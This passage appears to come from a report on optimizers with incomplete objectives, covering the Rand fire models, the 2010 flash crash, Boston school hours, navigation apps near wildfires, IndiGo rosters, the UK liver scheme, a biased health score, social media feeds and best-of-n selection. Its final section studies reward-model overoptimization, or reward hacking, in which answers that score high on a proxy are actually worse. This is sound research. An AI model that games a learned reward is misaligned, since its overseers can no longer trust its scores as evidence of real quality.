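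The modelers rejected the criticism. *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, published in *Management Science* in 1980, describes the Wallaces' comment as repeating old allegations without addressing the paper it was supposed to answer. Green and Kolesar later called emergency planning an area of considerable success and noted that agencies had used many of the models, particularly in New York. In *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* (2012), Kolesar tried to explain the fire project's "high impact", but a model can have a high impact even if its advice is bad.

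Demand was rising steeply before any of these closures, so they cannot explain all the fires. The changes of November 1972 removed only 1.6% of the companies, although the Wallaces object to a much longer series of cuts. A test could compare neighbourhoods that lost a company with similar ones that kept theirs, but this would be hard to do well because the analysts chose areas for closures based on their short response times, and those areas differed from others from the start.

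### The sell program of 6 May 2010

The harm was much quicker in the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. A fund wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the market. Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash* cites a *New York Times* report that the seller was the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed and that the contracts were worth $4.1 billion. The fund used a program meant to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. The program ran no search, so it is an optimizer only in the loose sense that it kept its sales close to a target. Unlike Dantzig's program, it could place orders by itself.

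Trading volume served as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. The program took no account of price or time. On most days, heavy trading probably means that many people are willing to buy. That day, according to the two federal market regulators, high-frequency traders bought the contracts and then resold them for lack of other buyers. Each resale added to the volume. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports the regulators' finding that the program sold more as volume rose.

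A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands k more times within the minute. Volume then settles at:

10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

With no resales, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales of each contract, it sells about 1,960, although nobody new wants to buy. With more than about ten, the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

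The program finished within 20 minutes, an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. Posner writes that a sale of this size usually took about five hours, which is 250 a minute. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was nearly 990 points below its opening level. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that 8,000 securities lost as much as 15% within minutes and then quickly recovered.

The trader could have prevented the program from selling in this way. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists the alternatives as selling the contracts in one block, giving the order to a broker or managing the sale in person. The trader could also have used a program that took price or time into account. Once the program was running, it needed no approval for each order, and the trader had only 20 minutes to reconsider.

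It is less clear that the sale caused the crash. Investors were already nervous about European debt. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that standing offers to buy E-Minis had fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. The $4.1 billion sale was worth about two-thirds of the morning's offers but more than one and a half times those that remained. Trading volume did not reveal this change. Euromoney found that the regulators' explanation had not convinced everyone in the business. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes one market participant who denied that its own trades had been disruptive, since the price had risen while it was trading. These objections count against the claim that one order brought down a healthy market, but it was still unwise to sell so many contracts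 with no limit on price.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's plan for new school hours never took effect because the people it would have affected saw it beforehand. In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools held a competition for better bus routes and help in changing start times. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Their routing program cut the number of buses by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, and the district kept using it.

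One bus can serve several schools if they open at different hours. Suppose three schools each need ten buses. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses, but if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all of them. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) wanted to save money this way while balancing other aims. They cited medical evidence that early starts harm high-school students. In the example, if the high school takes the latest slot, a school for younger children has to start at 7:30. Bertsimas and his colleagues also argued that districts' improvised methods could be unfair as well as expensive.

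Families had built their days around the existing hours. A child who starts an hour earlier also comes home an hour earlier, and somebody has to be there. Neither the number of buses nor a measure of teenagers' sleep reflects this. K-12 Dive, an education news site, lists after-school activities, transport and meal times among parents' concerns in other districts that proposed similar changes. Parents would notice at once if a timetable disrupted any of these, but a planner might not think to include them as constraints.

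Boston parents protested, and the district shelved the new start times. Like Anne Dantzig with the menus, the parents rejected what an optimizer had produced, but they had to oppose a public authority to do it. The district could have learned of their objections earlier by showing draft timetables to a few hundred families.

The protest shows that many families would not accept what the plan imposed on them, but not that its harms outweighed its benefits. K-12 Dive quotes Bertsimas as saying, "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture". He has a point, since families who would lose a convenient start time have more reason to speak up than families who would gain a slightly better one. If early starts do harm teenagers, keeping the old hours also did harm.

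### Routes towards the California fires

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a safe tool because it shows a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. In December 2017, during wildfires in Southern California, drivers reported on Twitter that navigation apps had directed them towards the flames, according to Carrier Management (2017).

The apps look for the quickest route, and driving is faster on an empty road. Suppose six kilometres of crowded motorway take 36 minutes at 10 km/h, while a parallel street of the same length through an evacuated neighbourhood takes about 7 minutes at 50 km/h. The apps will choose the street unless the data mark it as closed. People had fled the neighbourhood because it was dangerous, and their departure emptied its roads, which made the apps more likely to send drivers there.

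Los Angeles police advised drivers to be careful with navigation apps near the fires and to obey roadblocks. On 8 December, city councilman Paul Koretz introduced a motion stating that the apps had guided drivers into evacuation areas and caused congestion there, Orange County Coast reported. Waze worked with the city's transport department and marked about 150 road segments as closed, but found it hard to keep up with the fires.

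Officials could have marked roads as closed in the data sooner, and the companies could have excluded whole evacuation zones from their routes instead of single road segments. Drivers could refuse a route, and smoke or a roadblock would have warned many of them. Others, on an unfamiliar road in the dark, would have known only that the suggested route was faster.

The reports do not establish that anyone was hurt. A police spokesperson told Jalopnik that the department knew of no specific incidents (*LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*). Another police officer told CBS News that the advice was to use the apps with caution near the fires, not to stop using them. There is good evidence that officials feared this failure and that drivers complained of it, but there is no count of how many drivers the apps led into danger or helped escape.

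### IndiGo's rosters

In December 2025 India's largest airline, IndiGo, ran out of pilots it could legally schedule. An inquiry by India's aviation regulator found that the causes included "over-optimisation of operations" (News On AIR, 2026). The airline's managers had concentrated on getting the most use out of crews, aircraft and the network. Scroll.in adds that they designed rosters to maximize duty periods and left minimal margins for recovery.

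Maximizing crew utilization removes spare crew time, because spare time adds nothing to the measure. Suppose an airline uses 98% of its pilots' legal working hours, and a new rule cuts those hours by 5%. The old schedule now needs 103% of the legal hours, so about 3% of its flying has no crew. An airline that had used 90% would need only 95% and could keep its timetable. Like the optimal plans that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested, the tighter schedule fails after a small change because it had too little slack.

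The Crossbill reports that the regulator announced the new, tighter limits on duty hours and night operations in early 2024, well before the November 2025 deadline for full compliance. From 3 to 5 December IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed another 1,852, according to Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test*. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) puts the number of stranded passengers at more than 300,000. The regulator fined the airline 222 million rupees.

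IndiGo's managers had well over a year to hire pilots or cut flights. The regulator could have asked to see a workable roster before the rules took effect, and the inquiry also blamed "inadequate regulatory preparedness". The Wolters Kluwer article attributes part of the problem to the market, because rivals did not compete harder when the largest airline failed, contrary to the assumption in competition law.

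These findings concern managers' priorities, and none of the reports identifies a program that chose the rosters. The case is therefore good evidence about maximizing utilization, but we can learn little from it about software, since a clerk following the same instructions by hand could have removed the same slack.

### How far case reports can be trusted

These cases are evidence that competent organizations adopt measures that leave out something important and sometimes act on them for years. They are weaker evidence of harm from following a mindless optimizer's answer, and none is a clean example of it. New York comes closest, but the cause of the fires is disputed. The sell program placed its own orders, Boston rejected its timetable, nobody confirmed an injury from the navigation apps, and IndiGo's planners may not have used an optimizer.

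These cases were also published because something about them was interesting. Watts admits that he did not choose his cases at random, but argues that he needs only some examples of criteria that differ. Cases chosen this way are likewise enough to show that missing constraints can cause harm, but not how often they do.

Reports of successes are selective too. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* presents Boston as a blueprint for public policy and reports that a company Bertsimas started was in talks with almost 30 other districts. The same project produced both the prize-winning bus routes and the withdrawn timetable, so a reader who looked only for prizes or only for failures would find just one of them.

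Estimating a rate of harm requires counting the uses that went well. One badly harmed city would mean a rate of 5% if 20 cities had used a deployment model, but 0.05% if 2,000 had. Chaiken (1977), in *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies*, made a rare attempt at part of this count. He kept records on six models for emergency services for 18 months. One attracted no users, and another went to 39 agencies. More than half of the agencies that acquired a model used it, and for all but one model, nearly all users changed their operations as a result. He did not record whether those changes did good or harm.

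Case reports can also be biased the other way, because they overrepresent sudden, visible failures, which people are most likely to catch and correct. A rule that delays every fire engine by half a minute might cause more deaths over ten years than one spectacular mistake, but nobody would notice it from any single fire.

It is rarely clear whether the model or the institution was at fault, even when a failure is well documented. RAND supplied an analysis, and the Fire Department closed the companies. A fund chose a program with no price limit in a market already short of buyers. *Implementation*, the closing chapter of a textbook on urban operations research, draws on several such "war stories". The difficulties it describes include defining performance measures, specifying every constraint in advance and identifying everyone who makes the decision. Boston's planners might have learned of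 the missing constraints if they had counted parents among the decision-makers.

Fuller evidence requires records of every decision, including the uneventful ones. Navigation companies and airlines seldom publish such records, but public bodies that rank people for scarce help often have to keep them. Transplant services, for example, have to keep them for patients scored by the UK's liver scheme.

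## Measurements of scoring and ranking systems in use

### The UK's liver scheme

About 700 people in the UK are on the waiting list for a liver, and 69 died in one year before they got one, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Since March 2018, a computer program has ranked these patients whenever a liver becomes available from a donor who died of a brain injury. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, runs the program as part of its National Liver Offering Scheme. Before then, such livers went to the transplant centre in the donor's region, which chose a patient mainly by estimated need.

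The procedure has the parts of any optimization problem. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules. A few groups come first, such as people whose liver has suddenly failed. A random draw then reserves about one liver in ten for patients with unusual conditions, whom the program ranks by waiting time. For the rest, a patient's blood group must be compatible with the donor's and their weights must be within 20 kg of each other. Among the patients who satisfy these constraints, the one with the highest Transplant Benefit Score gets the first offer. The score uses 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor:

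score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains the score to patients as the difference between two chances of being alive in five years. This is a simplification, because typical scores are in the hundreds or thousands and only make sense as a number of days.

The score is a learned objective, because statisticians fitted both predictions to the records of past patients. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, describes the fitting. The first version of the score used data on 4,827 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and on 3,484 transplants from the same years.

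Survival without a transplant was harder to predict than survival with one. The sickest patients tended to get livers, so they left the waiting-list records before anyone could see how long they would have lived without one. Ignoring this would have made waiting look safer than it was, so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. They also had little data beyond two years, because by then most patients had received a liver, died or left the list.

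### Why a five-year limit favours older patients

The developers stopped counting at five years because they had no data beyond that. An example with invented figures for two patients shows the effect. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone knows exactly how long each would live.

| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 1 year | 3 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 12 years | 35 years |
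| Full gain | 11 years | 32 years |
| Gain within 5 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Gain within 10 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Gain within 20 years | 11 years | 17 years |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as much life, but the older one gets the liver. With a five-year limit, a patient who would live three years without a transplant can score at most two, however well the transplant goes. In this example, the younger patient comes first only if the limit is longer than 14 years.

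The limit also means that expected survival with a transplant has little effect on the score. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so their expected survival with a new liver is about four and a half years in most groups. The score is roughly a constant minus the patient's expected survival without a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the algorithm mostly measures need, even though its main advertised benefit was that it also accounted for survival after the operation.

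A modelling study published in May 2024 measured the effect of age. The researchers combined blood results and ages from Edinburgh's transplant unit with representative synthetic data, then calculated scores. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
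| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two age groups' predicted survival differed by about 600 days without a transplant but by only 26 days with one. Yet the groups were equally ill on three standard measures of liver disease. On the British measure, UKELD, patients normally need at least 49 points to join the transplant list. Some older patients could rank high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD score below 49, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

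This design shows how the formula ranks patients with given test results, but not who received livers or whether older patients really die so much sooner than younger ones with similar results. If they do, putting older patients first prevents deaths in the short term. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate.

Waiting times have changed as the study would suggest. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. BBC News found that the gap had since roughly quadrupled to 156 days, but incorrectly reported in its headline that young people waited four times longer.

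Whether the objective is misspecified depends on what people want from the scheme. The British Liver Trust distinguishes three possible goals: treating the sickest first, getting the most years from each liver, and giving the liver to whoever gains the most from it. The scheme officially pursues the third. By that standard, the five-year limit is a serious error because it ignores most of what a young patient gains. The same ranking is much easier to defend if the goal is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, which NHS Blood and Transplant's chief nurse emphasized to the BBC.

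A patient group pointed out this problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote in an official consultation that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that more years of life are lost when a younger patient dies, and that long waits damage careers and family plans. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the warning, could not tell why the developers kept the limit in 2018 and again when they revised the score in 2022. They suggest that people who examine an algorithm tend to concentrate on its inputs, although the quantity it predicts often matters more for fairness.

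### The cancer anomaly

The 2022 revision dealt with a different fault. The statisticians had fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, using 660 complete records for cancer and 3,859 for other liver disease. As a result, the score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival lowered the score, so the program rarely offered livers to cancer patients in the scheme's first three years. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) raised the problem in *The Lancet*, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

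The formulas were simple enough for anyone to read, but the absurdity appeared only when someone ran one patient's details through both. The original models treated every new patient as if they had joined the list in the earliest year of data (2006 for most patients, 2009 for those with cancer), which may have contributed to the problem. NHS Blood and Transplant later found that predicted survival varied greatly with the year chosen.

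A commenter on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cited a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it does not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted survival without a transplant.

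The scheme's monitoring committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group decided to set up a working group. The working group compared 14 simulations of how different versions of the score would have distributed livers among real patients from 2018–19, looking at deaths, total years of life, and how often a cancer patient came first. It also replaced the unreliable curve used to predict survival on the waiting list with one based partly on other registries and clinical knowledge. The new score took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant set one of its factors, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

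Dantzig could remove vinegar from his menu in a day, but this correction took longer because doctors and statisticians had to work out which of several modelling choices had caused the problem. The old score continued to rank patients in the meantime. In April 2025, seven patient organizations were still asking in a joint response (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025) whether the change had had its intended effect.

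### Deaths on the waiting list

The scheme's defenders have evidence about real outcomes, which the modelling study lacks. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues first simulated several ways of ranking patients, using records not used to build the models, and found that the benefit score did best. They then compared outcomes before and after 2018. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival after joining the list improved, and survival after transplant did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups, which suggests that the old system had served older patients badly.

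A longer record is available in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025. It follows adults who joined the list for a planned transplant, and shows where they stood a year later:

| Year joined | Transplanted | Died or became too ill | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015–16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016–17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
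| 2018–19 (scheme begins) | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019–20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020–21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021–22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022–23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

In the three years before the scheme, 10.9% of patients on the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. That share was 7.1% in the scheme's first two years and 8.7% in the last three years shown. It was lower than before the scheme even though the share of patients who received a liver within a year fell from 67% to 60% in those last three years, as one would expect if the scheme had become better at finding the patients in most danger.

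The improvement looks smaller over a longer period. Before the scheme, 12.9% of patients died or became too ill within two years of joining the waiting list, compared with 11.6% of those who joined between 2021 and 2023. Some of the deaths avoided in the first year may therefore have happened in the second, when many more people were still waiting.

This kind of comparison cannot separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes. The scheme replaced regional lists with a national one when it introduced the score, and a national list would probably have saved lives under any sensible ranking. The pandemic then disrupted transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant could have measured the score's effect by introducing the national list a year before the score, or by running the list for some months with each of two scores in turn.

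The same review records that an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019 accidentally introduced an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme. The change altered how many patients the program listed by name when it matched a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. The cause was an ordinary software error in a program that nobody had meant to alter, rather than a bad objective or a missing constraint. Any harm would be hard to trace, because patients cannot see the list and would not know they had dropped off it.

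### Who can overrule the score

Nothing in the liver scheme has a goal of its own. The program sorts a list and stops.

Surgeons often reject its answer. They have 45 minutes to decide whether an offered liver suits the patient. Patients who received any named offers got a median of two, and one patient got 34. But a surgeon who declines cannot choose another patient for the liver, because a centre can accept a named offer only for the person named. The declined liver moves down the list.

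A surgeon can therefore stop a transplant that looks unwise but cannot start one for a patient whom the score ranks too low, and may never see that patient's name. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had waited two years, discovered the score by accident. She then learned that no doctor could override it and that she could not appeal. A national panel does hear appeals from people refused a place on the list, but those who succeed get no extra priority.

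The program does not rank patients for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which make up about half of all donated livers. Doctors at the local centre choose who receives them. PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood, calls this a lifeline for some of its members. The institution also suspended the ranking from 27 March to 9 July 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, and let centres give any liver to whichever patient they judged most urgent.

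A committee has recommended replacing much of the scheme in a draft report. According to *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft by the charity PSC Support, the committee recommends a simpler score based on need that allows for quality of life and no longer uses age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal and would have a tool for calculating scores. The draft also notes that some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

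Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the committee had finished and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, who had co-signed the letter about the cancer anomaly, would lead the implementation. The new design therefore still had to be built at the start of 2026. NHS Blood and Transplant's undated web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the system in use, so the organisation has probably continued to rank patients with the old score during 2026.

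### A health score that predicted cost

The liver score at least predicts survival, which is part of what people care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program whose target was further from what people care about. US hospitals and insurers used it to find the patients with complex illnesses who most needed extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year.

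The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital, so they could compare patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic selection for the scheme, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 against 3.8.

The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. The bias came from using cost as the target. At the same level of health, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients because they received less care. A person who has trouble getting to a doctor has smaller bills, so an accurate cost prediction gives that person a low score.

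To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. When the target was total cost, 14% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 27% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions. This is stronger evidence about the cause than any available for the liver scheme, because only the target differed. The researchers did not follow the patients the program passed over, so their results show who missed out on help but not how much sicker those patients became as a result.

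The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, in October 2019. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring organizations it funds to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from such tools.

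This program had no goals either, and people could overrule it. Patients it scored above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. The researchers found that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, much less than changing the program's target would have. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can notice that the patient is sicker than the score suggests, but not that the score is also too low for thousands of others.

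### Social media feeds

A social media feed selects from a much larger set of options many times a day for each user. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's hypothetical recommendation system optimized engagement at the expense of everything its designers had left out of its objective. Researchers have since compared what real feeds promote with what users say they want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. For each user, they collected tweets from the platform's own ranking, which relied heavily on predicted clicks, replies and similar reactions. They also collected the latest tweets from accounts the user followed, in chronological order. The users then answered the same questions about both sets.

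Of the political tweets that the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. They slightly preferred the platform's selection of tweets overall to the chronological one, but not its selection of political tweets. Engagement was therefore a reasonable proxy for users' preferences in much of the feed, but a poor one for political tweets.

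The researchers also reordered the collected tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, because users tended to rate tweets from the other side low. Stated preference is also a proxy, and it omits any benefit of reading tweets that users would rather not see.

Because each user saw both selections, differences between users cannot explain the results. But the study shows only what the ranking promoted and how users reacted at the time. Testing whether a feed changes its users requires an experiment that alters the feed for some of them.

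Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. The extension let the researchers run the experiment without the platform's permission. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic acts. The extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others, while control groups kept the usual order.

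Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. After ten days, those who saw fewer hostile posts were about two points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were about two points colder. The shift is small for one person, but the researchers compare it with roughly three years of change in the US population. They detected no difference in the effect between the parties and did not test whether it lasted.

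Larger experiments that switched off the ranking altogether found no such effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their feelings about the other party, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

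The results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues moved one kind of post and left the rest of the ranking alone. A chronological feed replaces the whole ranking, and on Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources. These effects may have cancelled out. Replacing the ranking with a chronological feed, the simplest alternative, did little to reduce polarization over three months, but a ranking with a better objective might do more.

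Of the three systems, feeds come closest to being agents. They show posts without anyone's approval, run continuously, and learn from the reactions to those posts. But the company chose their objective. None of these experiments found that the ranking had formed a goal of its own, and their results can be explained without one.

Users can overrule a feed more easily than patients can overrule a score. They can scroll past a post, and on X they can switch to a chronological feed, although they cannot see which posts the ranking has left out. Switching also may not undo the ranking's effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. Neither change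 significantly affected feelings towards the other party. While the algorithm was on, users had started following conservative activists it promoted, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so posts from those accounts also appeared in the chronological feed.

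## Experiments in which a search maximizes a learned score

Operators choose how strongly the liver scheme and the social media feeds optimize, so outsiders can observe them at only one or two levels of optimization pressure. In a laboratory, researchers can raise the pressure step by step and measure the true quality of the result each time.

### Best-of-n selection

The simplest search of this kind chooses among answers from a language model:

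1. The language model writes n separate answers to the same question.
2. A reward model, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, gives each answer a score.
3. The program returns the answer with the highest score and discards the others.

Best-of-n selection is a non-agentic optimizer with a learned objective. It trains neither the model that generates answers nor the model that scores them, keeps no record of earlier questions, and stops once it has returned an answer. For a given pair of models, its optimization pressure depends only on n, the number of answers sampled per question.

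Researchers measure how far selection moves the output away from the model's ordinary answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The usual formula, with natural logarithms, is:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. The derivation starts by ranking all the answers the model could write by their score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Without selection, an answer's rank u is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The distance is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n.

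*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the distance. Suppose a model can write just two answers, each half the time. Sixteen attempts will almost certainly include the better one, so selection doubles its probability, and the true distance is log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, as with long texts. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is less than 0.0005.

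### Gold and proxy reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how the true quality of the selected answer changes as n, the number of answers to choose from, grows. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and his colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxy then selected the answers, and the gold model graded them.

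As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The following curve fitted the gold score well, with d as the square root of the distance:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the gain disappears. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Because d is the square root of the distance, doubling d means four times the distance. If quality peaked at n = 16, the gain would be gone at about 4,200 candidates. Beyond that, the selected answers would be worse than ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

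Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection helped less, but the peak came at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two kinds of error. The first is small random errors, which produce the optimizer's curse. These reduce the gain but cannot reverse it if they follow a bell curve, so Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline comes from the second kind, errors on answers that differ from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

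They also used the proxy for reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the answers instead of choosing among them. Gold scores again rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning moved further from the original model before the decline, but the two methods looked similar when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores. A program that only ranks finished answers can therefore fail in much the same way as one that trains a model.

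The experiment leaves out labeling errors, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Real labels come from people, who may prefer an answer that merely looks right.

### Over-selection with newer models

Researchers now usually call this decline reward hacking, although best-of-n selection involves no intention to cheat. It still occurs with recent reward models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model to generate up to 512 answers to each question. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy reached 79.3% at the best value of n and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model had learned to give high scores to long, step-by-step explanations, including wrong ones.

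More training data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold and proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. They also proved a ceiling on the gain, in a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

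gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is how far selection may move, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Even if every comparison helps with every question (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data's part of the ceiling only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Once K exceeds the data term, searching harder cannot raise the ceiling and may lower quality.

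With the smallest proxy, the best gain that Aouad and colleagues measured closely followed √(log M) (R² = 0.992). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), so the test hardly distinguishes the two, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly (0.571). The theory also suggests that with 100 times as many comparisons, a developer can usefully increase n, the number of candidates examined, by a factor of between 10 and 100.

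Whether over-selection happens at all depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers are spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, point out that selection succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When scores follow bell curves, the highest of n scores is roughly:

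average + spread × √(2 log n)

The average matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at about:

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and the spread of their scores is 1. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.4, the crossover comes at about 23 candidates. If it is 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000, and most users would never notice the problem. A small difference in the reward model can therefore determine whether a search of ordinary size is helpful or harmful.

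Yano and colleagues tested six highly ranked reward models on 10,000 answers per problem. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy usually rose more slowly than it would have with a perfect judge, and sometimes levelled off or fell.

Better judges improve the results of a search. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128 when the judge had 4 billion parameters. With a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy peaked at 63.2% with 64 candidates and fell to 62.2% with 128. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports that measurements of a reward model's quality on a small set of examples predicted the best-of-n curve in 15 settings with an average error of 2.9%. In two of those settings the curve was almost flat because the reward model's scores had almost no useful relation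 to quality.

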